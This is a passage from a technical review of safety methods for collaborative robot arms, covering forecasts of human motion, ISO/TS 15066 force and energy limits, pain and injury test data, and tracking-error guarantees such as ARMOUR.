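The vision study used real people and a target failure rate low enough to matter for certification, but it did not allow for a shift. Rahaman and colleagues did, but they tested their method on simulated agents and at a failure rate a thousand times higher. Generating the synthetic errors also lengthened each planning step from 42 milliseconds to as much as half a second, which is too slow for a robot arm beside someone's hands.

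*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) describes another drawback of enlarging every ball, in the context of safety filters. If the forecasts fail only in certain situations, standard conformal methods reach the required safety level by restricting the robot everywhere. For example, an arm whose forecasts are poor only near the steel fixture would have to slow down over the whole bench.

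### One error budget for 130 balls

The vision system's main guarantee applies to each joint at each moment separately, but the arm can hit any joint that is outside its ball. With 130 balls and a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 for each, the chance of at least one miss per forecast could be as high as 1.3%. Thumm and colleagues arrived at the same bound from their test data. At 25 forecasts per second, up to about 1,200 forecasts an hour could contain a miss.

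The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed miss rate equally among the balls. For an overall miss rate of 1 in 10,000, each ball is allowed 1 in 1.3 million, which requires about 1.3 million calibration movements. The correction is also stricter than necessary, because errors tend to occur together. If the forecast for the wrist is wrong, the one for the elbow probably is too.

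Wei and colleagues measured this waste on Human3.6M with a target of 90%. A method that divided the budget between time steps covered 98.0% of movements, with regions 3.6 times the volume of theirs. Their method chooses the thresholds for all time steps together, so that about 90% of calibration movements stay within every threshold, and uses the structure of the skeleton to shape the regions. The shape seems to matter most, since an earlier method that shared the budget between time steps but didn't use the skeleton still had regions 2.9 times as large as theirs. Wei and colleagues calibrated and tested on the same person in this experiment, so the results are not evidence about new people.

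Thumm and colleagues also tried scoring each calibration movement by its worst joint and moment, then taking one threshold for everything (the shared threshold in the table). This lowers the bound on dangerous failures by a factor of 50, but the median ball has 4.6 times the volume. The largest balls are even bigger than the worst-case ones, with 5% of balls holding more than 6.4 cubic metres, against 3.2 for the worst case. An arm could avoid this by always using the smaller of the two balls, provided people keep to the speed limit.

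### People who react to the robot

A worker who sees the arm speed up may pull back, hesitate or reach in earlier. The radius affects how the arm moves, which affects how the worker moves, which changes the radius the arm needs. Calibration data collected before the arm's behaviour changed are then out of date.

Binny and Dixit simulated vehicles that avoid each other. With three vehicles and a single calibration, 40.4% of positions fell outside the prediction regions, against a target of 10%. With two vehicles, only 0.3% fell outside, against an allowed 15%, and the cautious vehicle sometimes got stuck. Four rounds of recalibration with fresh data brought the three-vehicle figure down to 11.0%, or 7.1% when they also retrained the predictor in each round. Without retraining, the regions started changing again when recalibration continued past the fourth round.

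Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add a margin before each change in the robot's behaviour:

new radius = q + L × (change in the robot's commands)

Here q is the radius from the latest data, and L limits how far a person's path can shift for a given change in the commands. In the simulation, a pedestrian moved away from a car, and the predictor did not account for this. With a fixed radius of about 0.54 metres, coverage fell to almost zero. With the margin, the radius settled at about 0.78 metres and coverage stayed at the 90% target.

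The margin depends on the robot's new behaviour, which depends on the new radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve this with a number κ, which combines L with how strongly the robot's plan responds to the radius. If κ is below 1 and the latest data support a radius q smaller than the current radius r, the new radius is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). With r at 2 metres, q at 0.8 metres and κ at 0.5, the radius may shrink to 1.2 metres in this update, which is only part of the reduction to 0.8.

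The method needs a starting radius that is already safe, and a value for L. In a simulation, L follows from the equations, but for a real worker somebody would have to measure it. The pedestrian study also used 1,000 new runs after every change, which would take more than eight hours at one handover every 30 seconds. An arm that learns from each correction would change again long before the calibration was finished.

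Adaptive conformal methods avoid separate rounds by adjusting the ball during operation, typically enlarging it after a miss and shrinking it after successes. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues and Rahaman and colleagues object that the guarantee from such methods holds only on average over time. The misses may cluster in the first minutes with a new worker, and the ball grows only after the worker has left it.

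### Lowering confidence in the forecast

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, proposed making forecasts less certain as soon as a person departs from them. In this approach, a person chooses a movement u with a probability proportional to

exp(β × Q(u))

where Q(u) measures how well the movement serves the person's presumed goal. A high β means that the person nearly always takes the best movement, and a β near zero means that all movements are about equally likely. The robot's software updates its estimate of β with every observation.

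Suppose the worker can reach for the tray (Q = 0) or turn elsewhere (Q = −2), and the software starts with equal probabilities for β = 1.5 and β = 0.1. The probability of turning elsewhere is about 5% if β = 1.5 and about 45% if β = 0.1. If the worker does turn elsewhere, that single observation raises the probability of β = 0.1 from 50% to about 90%, without any calibration data, and the next forecast spreads out in all directions.

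In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested such a model on a wheeled robot in a room with up to five people. At first the robot was too cautious because the forecasts filled most of the free space. The researchers solved this by excluding fast movement from the forecasts for anyone standing still, which also excludes a sudden grab by a worker at a bench. They attributed near-misses to tracking errors and a model that did not match how people moved. They also noticed that people often changed their behaviour because of the robot.

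Even at its lowest confidence, when it treats the person as moving at random, the model does not produce a worst-case set. Random movement rarely takes a person straight towards the robot at top speed, so the forecast gives that case a very low probability. Falling back to the worst-case ball covers it, but the switch can come too late. Suppose the worker's hand is 40 centimetres from the arm's path and the forecast ball has a radius of 28 centimetres, so the arm runs at full speed. If the monitor then rejects the forecast, the arm needs up to 0.4 seconds to stop, but a hand moving at 2.0 metres per second covers the 40 centimetres in 0.2 seconds.

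Falling back also reduces the time the robot spends working. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets out a sequence of fallbacks that starts with a safe stop and ends with a call for a human operator. It requires engineers to report how often the robot uses each fallback, along with the robot's collision rate. A more cautious design would use forecasts only to choose the arm's route, and worst-case sets to determine whether the arm may move. The arm would still have to stop whenever a hand came close, but good forecasts would make these stops less frequent.

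## How injury limits become limits on robot speed

An arm that stops whenever a hand comes close gets little done at a shared bench. Power and force limiting lets the arm keep moving when people are near. The limits for pain and injury are forces and pressures on the body, but the controller sets the arm's speed, so engineers need to know how fast the arm can move without exceeding a given force limit.

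Driving the arm into a force sensor can show whether a given speed keeps contact within injury limits. But as Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, this requires costly equipment and stops production every time the application changes. A formula is more practical for an arm that is reprogrammed with every correction.

### Two masses and a spring

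ISO/TS 15066 models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The mass mR stands for the arm, mH for the body part, and the spring for soft tissue of stiffness k. Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit from the moment the tissue is most compressed.

Suppose that the arm meets a resting hand at speed v. The tissue compresses, the arm slows down and the hand picks up speed. The force peaks when both move at the same speed w. Momentum stays constant, so

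w = mR × v / (mR + mH)

By then, the energy of motion has fallen by

½ mR v² − ½ (mR + mH) w² = ½ × mR mH / (mR + mH) × v²

Without friction, all of this energy is now in the tissue. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/(2k), so if F is the largest force the body part may take, the tissue may store at most

U = F² / (2k)

Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

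v = √(2U × (1/mR + 1/mH))

The force has already peaked, so it does not matter whether the hand then bounces off or stays in contact. The standard reaches the same limit by assuming a collision without bounce, but Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary.

The permitted speed is proportional to the permitted force F, so the arm may hit a body part twice as fast if that part tolerates twice the force. Where the limit is a pressure, the permitted force is that pressure multiplied by the contact area, so doubling the area doubles the permitted speed, as Zanella and colleagues point out. At the bench, the contact area depends on the part the gripper is holding.

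For a numerical example, take an arm with a mass of 4.261 kg at the point of contact, which Thumm and colleagues calculated for their robot in one test. The standard gives a hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg and an energy limit of 0.49 joules for blunt contact. Then

v = √(2 × 0.49 × (1/4.261 + 1/0.6)) ≈ 1.37 metres per second

This limit applies to the speed of the arm relative to the hand. A worker who reaches towards a stationary arm at 1.6 metres per second exceeds it, and the tissue has to absorb 0.67 joules. The guarantee for SARA shield excludes this case by assumption. In *Online Verification of Impact-Force-Limiting Control for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Liu and Althoff allow for hand speeds of up to 2.0 metres per second when they predict the force, but they count a stationary robot as safe by definition.

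### When the hand cannot move away

If the hand is resting against the steel fixture, it can't recoil. It then behaves like an infinitely heavy object, so 1/mH is zero and the formula becomes

v = √(2U / mR)

For the same arm and the same injury limit, the maximum speed is 0.48 metres per second if the hand is clamped, instead of 1.37 if it is free to move. At 1.37 metres per second, the arm carries 4.0 joules. The tissue of a free hand absorbs only 0.49 joules of this because the hand moves out of the way, whereas a clamped hand would have to absorb all of it.

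A robot arm's mass has little effect on its permitted speed when the person's hand is free to move. Even an infinitely heavy arm could hit a free hand at 1.28 metres per second without exceeding the injury limit. If the hand is clamped, quadrupling the arm's mass halves the permitted speed. Legs are closer to the clamped case because a standing person can't pull a leg back from the impact. The standard therefore assigns a thigh the mass of the whole body, 75 kg, although the thigh itself weighs about 10 kg.

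The arm may also keep pressing on a trapped hand after the impact. For contact that lasts half a second or more, the standard halves the force limit for most body parts. The limit of 0.49 joules is for brief contact. Halving the force cuts the energy to a quarter, or 0.12 joules, which lowers the robot's speed limit for a clamped hand to 0.24 metres per second.

Zanella and colleagues recommend this combination of the lower force limit and an immovable hand. The standard uses the lower force limit but still treats the hand as free to recoil. In the example, this permits a speed of 0.68 metres per second, at which the robot's arm carries eight times the energy that the clamped hand may absorb. In their comparison, the gap between the two calculations was largest for the neck, hands and arms, which are soft and light. This looks like a weakness in the standard's formula, and an engineer who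 relies on calculation alone should use the stricter version wherever a hand could get trapped.

According to Thumm and colleagues, a hand can get trapped between a robot arm and a fixture only if the gap is narrower than the hand and some point on the arm is moving towards the fixture. Checking only the nearest point is not enough, because one end of an arm link can move away from the fixture while the other end moves towards it. Two links of the arm can also trap a hand between them. If the worker has one hand on top of the other, the gap has to be wider than both together to rule out trapping.

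### How heavy the arm is at the point of contact

The mass in the formula is not what the arm weighs on a scale. When something pushes on the gripper, some joints give way easily and others don't, so the arm feels light in some directions and heavy in others. The *reflected mass* is the mass that a person struck by the arm would feel at the contact point in the direction of impact. For an impact in the direction u, it is

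mR = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

where the matrix M describes the arm's inertia as seen from its joints, and J converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. Both change with the arm's pose.

ISO/TS 15066 uses a simpler estimate, half the mass of all moving parts plus the payload. This estimate can be too high or too low. For a uniform 12 kg rod hinged at one end, it gives 6 kg everywhere along the rod. The reflected mass is 4 kg at the tip, one third of the rod's mass, and 16 kg at the midpoint, four thirds of the rod's mass, because a push closer to the hinge has less leverage.

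With a clamped hand and a limit of 0.49 joules, the standard's estimate permits 0.40 metres per second at both the tip and the midpoint. This is slower than necessary at the tip, where 0.49 metres per second would be safe, but too fast at the midpoint, where the limit should be 0.25 metres per second. A hit at the midpoint at 0.40 metres per second would deliver 1.3 joules, nearly three times what the hand may absorb.

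On real arms, the estimate seems to be overcautious more often than unsafe. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) attributes large overestimates to the rule ignoring pose and direction. Zanella and colleagues calculated reflected masses for a Franka arm at positions throughout its workspace, in 20 directions at each. For free contact with the chest, the speed permitted with the standard's 5.5 kg estimate was 57% of the average permitted with the reflected mass. For the hand, it was 90%, because the hand's own small mass dominates the formula. But these averages don't rule out harm in poses where the reflected mass is higher than the estimate.

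Calculating the reflected mass requires knowing the load. A 2 kg part in the gripper raises the example's reflected mass from 4.261 kg to at least 6.3 kg, which lowers the speed limit for a clamped hand from 0.48 to 0.40 metres per second. If the software assumed an empty gripper, an impact at 0.48 metres per second would deliver 0.72 joules instead of 0.49.

Calculating the reflected mass also requires knowing the direction of impact, which nobody knows in advance. Some researchers average the reflected mass over all directions, but Thumm and colleagues object that an average cannot support a guarantee. SARA shield instead adds up the kinetic energy of the arm's links up to the one that makes contact. This total is at least as large as the energy calculated from the reflected mass for any direction of impact, so the method is safe but somewhat conservative.

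### Sharp edges and admissible energies

Half a joule may cause no more than slight pain when spread over a rounded cover, but it can cut the skin when concentrated at the corner of a metal part. The table shows the energies, in joules, that Thumm and colleagues allow in SARA shield. The blunt values come from the standard and apply to both free and clamped contact. A wedge is a straight ridge with a 90-degree angle, an edge is the corner of a tetrahedron, and a sheet is the rim of a plate about 1.5 millimetres thick.

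| Body part | Blunt | Wedge, clamped | Wedge, free | Edge, clamped | Edge, free | Sheet, clamped | Sheet, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.375 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| Forearm | 1.3 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.375 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| Upper arm | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

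If the arm in the example could press a sharp edge onto a clamped hand, the limit of 0.02 joules would allow a speed of only about 0.10 metres per second. At 0.25 metres per second, which engineers often treat as a safe "reduced speed" for any contact, the arm carries 0.13 joules. That is more than six times the limit for a clamped edge, and it also exceeds the limits for a clamped wedge or sheet. An arm with a reflected mass above about 16 kg would exceed even the blunt limit for a clamped hand at that speed.

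Redesigning the bench can therefore raise the speed limit more than a better controller can. Covering the edge would raise the limit from 0.10 to 0.48 metres per second, and moving the fixture so that it can't trap a hand would raise it to 1.37.

The face has by far the lowest limit for blunt impacts, so it determines the maximum speed whenever the system can't identify which body part the arm might hit. For the Franka arm, Zanella and colleagues calculate a limit of 0.15 metres per second in that case, or 0.10 if clamping is possible. If the system detected that only a free hand was within reach, the average limit would be 2.2 metres per second.

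The table's limit for hitting a free hand is higher for a wedge (2.0 joules) than for a rounded cover (0.49 joules), partly because the two values measure different energies. The standard's 0.49 joules is the energy the tissue may store, while the wedge value is the energy of the whole striking mass. An arm that hits a free hand with a blunt surface may carry 4.0 joules before the tissue reaches its limit. When all the limits are given as the energy of the striking mass, they fall as expected, from 4.0 joules for a blunt surface to 2.0 for a wedge, 0.9 for a sheet and 0.375 for an edge. SARA shield compares the arm's whole energy with the table in every case, so it limits the example arm to 0.48 metres per second for blunt contact even when the hand is free.

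### Evidence from pig feet

The limits for sharp shapes come from tests on animal tissue. For the clamping limits, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues dropped weights of 0.5 to 8 kg onto the small rear claws of pig feet, which resemble human fingers, in 351 tests. They added 117 tests on chicken drumsticks because heat treatment at slaughter toughens pig skin.

*Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (Kirschner, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports 720 free-contact collisions between two pendulums. One carried the impactor and the other carried part of a pig's foot, with weights to imitate either a hand and forearm or a whole arm. At speeds up to about 0.5 metres per second, the wedge and sheet impactors never cut the skin. The edge impactor cut it in none of the collisions with the simulated hand and forearm and in 17% of those with the simulated whole arm.

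Real collisions are seldom exactly perpendicular. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,080 more collisions in which the impactor struck at an angle and slid along the skin. Injuries occurred in 11% of cases at 45 degrees and 19% at 70 degrees. The skin withstood more than twice as much energy in glancing hits as in perpendicular ones, so assuming a perpendicular hit is cautious for hands and fingers.

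The limits may be too high. Kirschner and colleagues set each threshold at the fifth percentile of the energies that caused injury, so a few injuries occurred below it. In the glancing tests, the edge sometimes cut the skin even at the lowest energies they tried, so they have not yet found a safe level for that shape. They also expect human skin to withstand no more than pig skin. For the chest and upper arm, Thumm and colleagues assume that the skin resembles that of a pig's claw.

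### People, pain and brief impacts

ISO/TS 15066 takes its pressure limits for blunt contact from a University of Mainz study, in which researchers pressed a small metal block against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The specification doubles these limits for contact shorter than half a second, except on the skull, forehead and face. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 keeps the same values.

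The standard sets its pressure limits at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, so three quarters of the people tested reported pain at or below the limit. A limit that prevented pain in most people would have to be considerably lower.

The force limits for blunt contact have weaker support. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) report in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* that these limits come from a survey of earlier literature and are preliminary. To develop replacements, they tested 112 people at 28 places on the body. They simulated clamping by pressing slowly until the person felt pain, and impacts by swinging a pendulum a little faster each time until it hurt.

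With blunt surfaces, people tolerated on average 1.8 times as much force in an impact as in slow clamping, so the standard's factor of two is roughly right. But the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 depending on the part of the body, and at the lower end, doubling the clamping limit would permit far too much force. The average ratio for pressure, measured with the smaller metal block, was 2.8. The study's proposed clamping limits for hands and fingers are between 120 and 160 newtons, close to the 140 that Liu and Althoff use for a clamped hand.

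The pressure results agree much less well. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz procedure with 11 people. The Mainz pressures were on average 2.8 times as high as theirs, and almost seven times as high at the abdomen. Since speed is proportional to pressure, an error of that size would make the permitted speed several times too high. Eleven people are too few to establish which values are right, but a separate study of 90 men found pressures much closer to those of Behrens and colleagues than to the Mainz values. Behrens and colleagues also note that the Mainz pressure for the abdomen is inconsistent with the force reported there.

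In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, people began to feel pain below the standard's limits but reached the most they could bear only above them. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports impact tests on 37 people and finds that thresholds vary considerably between studies because the contact conditions differ.

The limits also depend on who works near the robot. Behrens and colleagues found lower thresholds for women than for men at many places on the body. For the palm, they propose a clamping limit of 150 newtons for a workforce that is 70% male. Their model gives about 107 newtons for an all-female workforce, which would lower the permitted speed by more than a quarter. They accepted only working-age people without relevant health conditions, and the Mainz participants were also healthy adults, so neither study supports using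 these limits around children or frail older people. Nobody has tested impacts to the side of the neck, because the physicians on the newer study considered them too dangerous. The proposed limit for that area is an estimate based on the temple.

The standard's spring model of a hand is also crude. Liu and Althoff cite experiments in which it predicted collision forces poorly. They added damping to the model and fitted it to 84 collisions between a robot and one researcher's hand. To cover every force they measured with the hand free, the model needed an error margin of up to 85 newtons, more than a third of the 220 newtons they allow for a brief impact. Other hands would probably require a wider margin.

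Thumm and colleagues checked the energy limits on their robot by driving it into a certified measuring device, five times for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts. None of the 100 impacts exceeded the force that corresponds to the energy limit. The device imitates tissue with a set stiffness, so it fits the spring model better than a hand does. The test confirms that the arm kept to its limits but can't show that the limits are right for people.

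### Pain or injury as the limit

ISO/TS 15066 limits unintended contact to the onset of pain and permits no injury, however slight. A pain limit has the advantage that researchers can measure it in volunteers without hurting them much. Behrens and colleagues made roughly 29,000 observations without causing even a slight injury. Data on minor injuries are scarcer because, as Zanella and colleagues explain, most injury research relies on dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which provide little information about bruises.

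The disadvantages of basing limits on pain are that pain depends partly on a person's emotional state and that the limits make robots slow. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the level at which pain begins. If that ratio holds for force, a limit based on bruising would let the example arm touch a clamped hand at 1.4 metres per second instead of 0.48. They suggest that future standards might include limits like this one, which permit slightly more severe contact.

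A limit that prevents injury but allows pain may be acceptable for a robot that touches someone once a year. But if an arm hands over parts at a bench all day, a worker who gets a painful knock from it every hour will not want to stand next to it, even if the knocks never leave a bruise. For blunt contact, pain therefore seems a better limit than injury.

A limit based on pain from blunt contact does not prevent injury from sharp parts. The tests on pig claws produced cuts at energies well below the standard's blunt limits, so an arm that handles sharp parts needs a separate limit for skin damage. Current standards treat even a paper cut as unacceptable, although Kirschner and colleagues think this could change if people came to tolerate rare, small cuts. A blow can also hurt without breaking the skin, so the arm should keep to whichever of the two limits gives the lower speed.

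## From a bound on disturbance to a bound on deviation

The limits on distance and contact speed apply to the arm's actual motion, which disturbances push away from the planned motion. The separation distance for the bench included one centimetre, the term Zr, for uncertainty about the arm's position, and a bounded-deviation guarantee has to justify that allowance. The proof for motion in one direction takes a few lines, and the methods for whole arms extend the same idea.

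### The width of the tube

Let e be the gap between the gripper's planned and actual positions along one direction. Suppose that the controller corrects the error at a speed proportional to its size, so that

ė = −λe + w

Here ė is the rate at which the error changes, λ says how strongly the controller corrects, and w is the disturbance, expressed as the speed at which it moves the gripper off its plan. If λ is 10 per second, a gripper that is 2 centimetres off its path moves back at 20 centimetres per second. The proof assumes that the size of w never exceeds the disturbance bound W. The solution of the equation is

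e(t) = e(0) × exp(−λt) + ∫₀ᵗ exp(−λ(t − s)) × w(s) ds

The first term is the starting error, which dies away. The integral adds up all past disturbances, each reduced according to how long the controller has had to correct it. It is largest when w pushes in one direction at full strength the whole time, which gives

|e(t)| ≤ |e(0)| × exp(−λt) + W/λ

If W is 0.1 metres per second, W/λ is 1 centimetre, so the tube extends that far to each side of the plan. If the gripper picks up a part that the software does not account for and W rises to 0.3 metres per second, the tube extends 3 centimetres to each side. A constant push of strength W moves the gripper to the edge of the tube, so no proof can establish a narrower tube from the same W and λ.

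At the edge of the tube, the correction speed is exactly W, which is enough to cancel the strongest push. An error inside the tube therefore stays inside, so the tube is an invariant set.

The equation also limits the error in speed. Inside the tube, the correction and the disturbance are each at most W, so the gripper's speed is off by at most 2W, whatever the value of λ. If W is 0.1, that is 0.2 metres per second. Where the arm could clamp a hand and the contact limit is 0.48 metres per second, the planned speed must therefore stay below 0.28. If W is 0.3, the speed error alone could reach 0.6, so no plan would be provably safe there.

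A larger λ narrows the tube. Raising it to 30 per second would bring the tube back to 1 centimetre with the heavy part in the gripper. But an arm that corrects strongly also resists a person who pushes it. *Mass-Adaptive Admittance Control for Robotic Manipulators* (2025) reports that stiffening a UR5e arm offset the sag from an unknown payload but made the arm less tolerant of small outside forces. Estimating the payload's mass reduced the sag without this drawback.

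### From one direction to a whole arm

An arm has several joints, each with a position and a speed, and they all affect one another. A *Lyapunov function* reduces the whole error to one number, for example

V = √(eᵀPe)

where e now lists all the position and speed errors and the matrix P weights them. If the controller shrinks V at the rate λ and the disturbance can raise it by at most W per second, the earlier proof applies with V in place of |e|. The tube's cross-section is then an ellipsoid, the set of errors for which V is at most W/λ.

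Wullt, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Convex Model Predictive Control with collision avoidance guarantees for robot manipulators*, use a version that runs in time steps. If a share ρ of the error remains after each step and the disturbance adds up to β, the tube's size δ changes as

δ₊ = ρδ + β

and settles at β/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9 and β = 1 millimetre, it settles at 1 centimetre. In their method, β grows with the planned speed and acceleration, because errors in the arm's assumed masses matter more during fast motion. The tube is therefore narrow when the arm moves slowly, but it does not vanish at rest, since gravity still pulls on a part of unknown weight. Wrong masses also make the corrections less accurate, which raises ρ. If ρ reaches 1, the tube grows without limit, so the guarantee requires the uncertainty to be small enough.

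Wullt and colleagues use this tube in *tube-based predictive control*. In every cycle, an optimiser tightens all limits by the width of the tube and plans the next stretch of motion within them, while a feedback controller keeps the arm inside the tube. The arm therefore stays within the original limits. For linear systems, engineers can compute the tube and the plan separately, as Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) explain in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*. Arms are not linear, so Wullt and colleagues first cancel the known nonlinear forces and treat what remains as disturbance. In simulations of a six-joint industrial robot, their method tolerated more model error than the alternatives and moved the robot faster.

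An ellipsoid usually includes some errors that can never occur. A *robust invariant set* is a set that the error cannot leave under any allowed disturbance, and the smallest such set is the tightest cross-section. For a linear system, this set combines the possible effects of the latest disturbance, the previous one after one step of correction, and so on. For nonlinear systems, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Terminal Constraints* that invariant sets are generally intractable to compute exactly and that approximating them can invalidate the guarantee. Even an approximation that lies entirely within the largest safe set may fail, because the arm may have to pass through the part it leaves out to stop.

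Random simulation is an easier way to estimate a tube. *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots* (2025) uses it for a tiny flying robot. But random disturbances tend to cancel out. In the example with a 1 centimetre tube, a simulation that draws a new disturbance between −W and W every millisecond gives a typical error of only 0.4 millimetres. A part that is heavier than expected pulls constantly in the same direction, which random draws almost never do.

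*Contraction* gives a tube that does not depend on the plan, which suits an arm whose plans change with every correction from a worker. The designer proves that any two nearby motions under the same controller approach each other at a rate of at least λ, rather than proving that the arm approaches one chosen motion. The distance between the planned and disturbed motions therefore stays below the decaying initial distance plus W/λ. The difficulty is finding a way of measuring distance (a *metric*) in which all motions converge. Converting back to centimetres can also widen the tube, because a small distance in the metric may be a larger one in space.

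FaSTrack, a method developed at the University of California, Berkeley, computes the error bound in advance by solving a two-player game. One player moves a simple planning model, such as a point that can change direction instantly, and picks the disturbance, trying to get as far from the robot as possible. The other player controls the robot and tries to stay close. The largest distance the first player can force is the error bound, and the second player's best strategy is the tracking controller. While the robot runs, a fast planner only has to keep the planning model at least that far from every obstacle.

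Some of that distance comes from the simple planning model. If the planned point reverses instantly from 0.2 metres per second forwards to 0.2 backwards, an arm that was exactly on the point and can brake at 3.3 metres per second squared ends up 2.4 centimetres away before it starts to catch up, even without any disturbance.

Solving the game means solving a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, usually on a grid over all states. With 100 grid points for each variable, a system with one position and one speed needs 10,000 points, while a seven-joint arm with 14 variables needs 10²⁸. Lunardi and colleagues note that neural networks can approximate solutions in higher dimensions, but that these approximations have no formal guarantee.

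| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | Model, controller and W | An ellipsoid that contains the error | One optimisation in advance, quick for linear models |
| Robust invariant set | Model, controller and the set of disturbances | The tightest tube, for linear models | Manageable for small linear models, generally intractable for nonlinear ones |
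| Tube-based predictive control | A tube, the limits and a goal | A plan whose whole tube meets the limits | An optimisation in every planning cycle |
| Contraction | Nonlinear model, metric and W | A tube that fits any feasible plan | A search for the metric in advance, hard with many joints |
| FaSTrack | Full model, planning model and W | An error bound and a tracking controller | A computation in advance that grows exponentially with the number of variables |

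### ARMOUR

*Can’t Touch This* (Michaux, Holmes and colleagues, 2023) presents ARMOUR, a planner and controller for robot arms. ARMOUR starts from intervals that contain the true mass, centre of mass and inertia of every link. In the simulations, each link's mass could differ from its nominal value by up to 3%.

The controller calculates the torque that the arm would need if its masses had their nominal values. It then uses interval arithmetic to bound how wrong this torque could be, and adds a corrective torque where necessary. The proof concerns a combined error r, which for each joint is

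r = ė + 5e

The equation ė = −5e + r is the one from the beginning of this section, with λ = 5 and r in place of the disturbance. The controller keeps an energy-like quantity, ½ rᵀMr, below 0.01, where M is the arm's inertia matrix. The smallest eigenvalue of M is 5.096, so r cannot exceed √(2 × 0.01/5.096), or 0.063 radians per second. Dividing by 5 gives a position error of at most 0.0125 radians, about 0.7 degrees, for each joint. An error of that size in one joint moves a gripper 0.8 metres from it by 1 centimetre.

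The value 5.096 comes from sampling a million poses. If an unsampled pose had a lower value, the true bound would be wider. The speed error is at most twice the bound on r, or 0.125 radians per second. Michaux and colleagues print 0.025, which is twice the position error and disagrees with their formula. The difference matters for contact limits because, at 0.8 metres, the bound on speed error is 10 centimetres per second instead of 2.

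In the one-direction example, a heavier part widens the tube. In ARMOUR, the engineer instead fixes the tube's width by choosing the threshold, and greater uncertainty raises the torque needed to keep the arm inside. As the uncertainty in mass and inertia increased from 0 to 30%, this torque grew much less than with an earlier controller set to the same error bound.

The planner chooses one number per joint, which sets where that joint comes to rest. Each plan lasts one second, ends at a standstill and moves each joint at most 3.75 degrees from its starting angle. For each short time interval, the software computes the space the arm could sweep through under any choice of these numbers, and widens it by the tracking error. It does this with *polynomial zonotopes*, sets described by polynomials whose variables range from −1 to 1. Fixing the variables that represent the planner's choice gives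 the space swept by one plan, so the software does not have to repeat the whole computation for each candidate.

An optimiser then has half a second to find the plan that gets closest to the next waypoint while keeping the widened arm clear of obstacles and the torques within the motors' limits. If it finds nothing, the arm completes the stop at the end of its previous plan.

Michaux and colleagues tested ARMOUR on a simulated seven-joint Kinova arm in 100 random scenes with 13 to 40 obstacles. They compared it with ARMTD, their earlier planner, and with CHOMP, a widely used trajectory optimiser without a safety guarantee. Both received the exact masses.

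| Planner | Reached the goal | Crashed | Stopped safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOUR | 92 | 0 | 8 |
| ARMTD | 72 | 0 | 28 |
| CHOMP | 87 | 13 | 0 |

ARMOUR took 365 milliseconds on average to plan each motion. In seven harder scenes, such as reaching through a small window, it aimed straight at the goal and stopped safely every time. With waypoints from a better route planner, it completed six of the scenes. CHOMP crashed in all seven.

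Much less evidence came from hardware. As of 2023, there had been only one demonstration, with a dumbbell of about 0.9 kilograms whose mass was assumed to vary by at most 27 grams either way. Parts in a mixed tray would vary far more in mass. The obstacles in the demonstration stood still, so an arm near a worker would also need the human predictions described earlier.

### What has improved since 2023

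*Provably-Safe, Online System Identification* (Zhang, Zhou and Vasudevan, 2025) describes how the arm can measure its payload while keeping ARMOUR's guarantee. The arm starts with a wide interval for the mass of the gripper and its load, from 1.2 to 5.2 kilograms. It then makes four motions, checked by ARMOUR and chosen to reveal as much as possible about the load. From the torque readings, the software computes a narrower interval that must contain the true mass if the sensor errors stay within their bounds.

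The method was tested on a real Kinova arm with dumbbells of 1.8 to 3.6 kilograms. In two tasks the arm had to stack the dumbbells around an obstacle, and in a third it had to carry the heaviest one close to several obstacles. Five runs of each task gave the same outcome every time. Of the methods compared, only this one completed all three tasks. The measuring motions took 7.5 seconds, which would be a quarter of the cycle for an arm that hands over a part every 30 seconds.

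The controller in *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (Liu, Zhang and Lin, 2026) continuously estimates the disturbance and cancels it, so only the error in the estimate pushes the arm off its plan. In the one-direction example, if the heavy part adds a steady 0.3 metres per second and the error in the estimate shrinks at a rate of 50 per second, the gripper strays at most 4 millimetres instead of 3 centimetres. On a Franka arm, the controller followed its path to within millimetres under various disturbances, including a bottle of sloshing liquid attached during the run.

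Their guarantee is certain only if the disturbance's maximum rate of change is known. They estimate this rate from a sliding window of recent data with conformal prediction, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. The method assumes that the data in the window are exchangeable. But when someone hangs a bottle on the arm, the disturbance jumps, and the window at first contains only data from before the jump.

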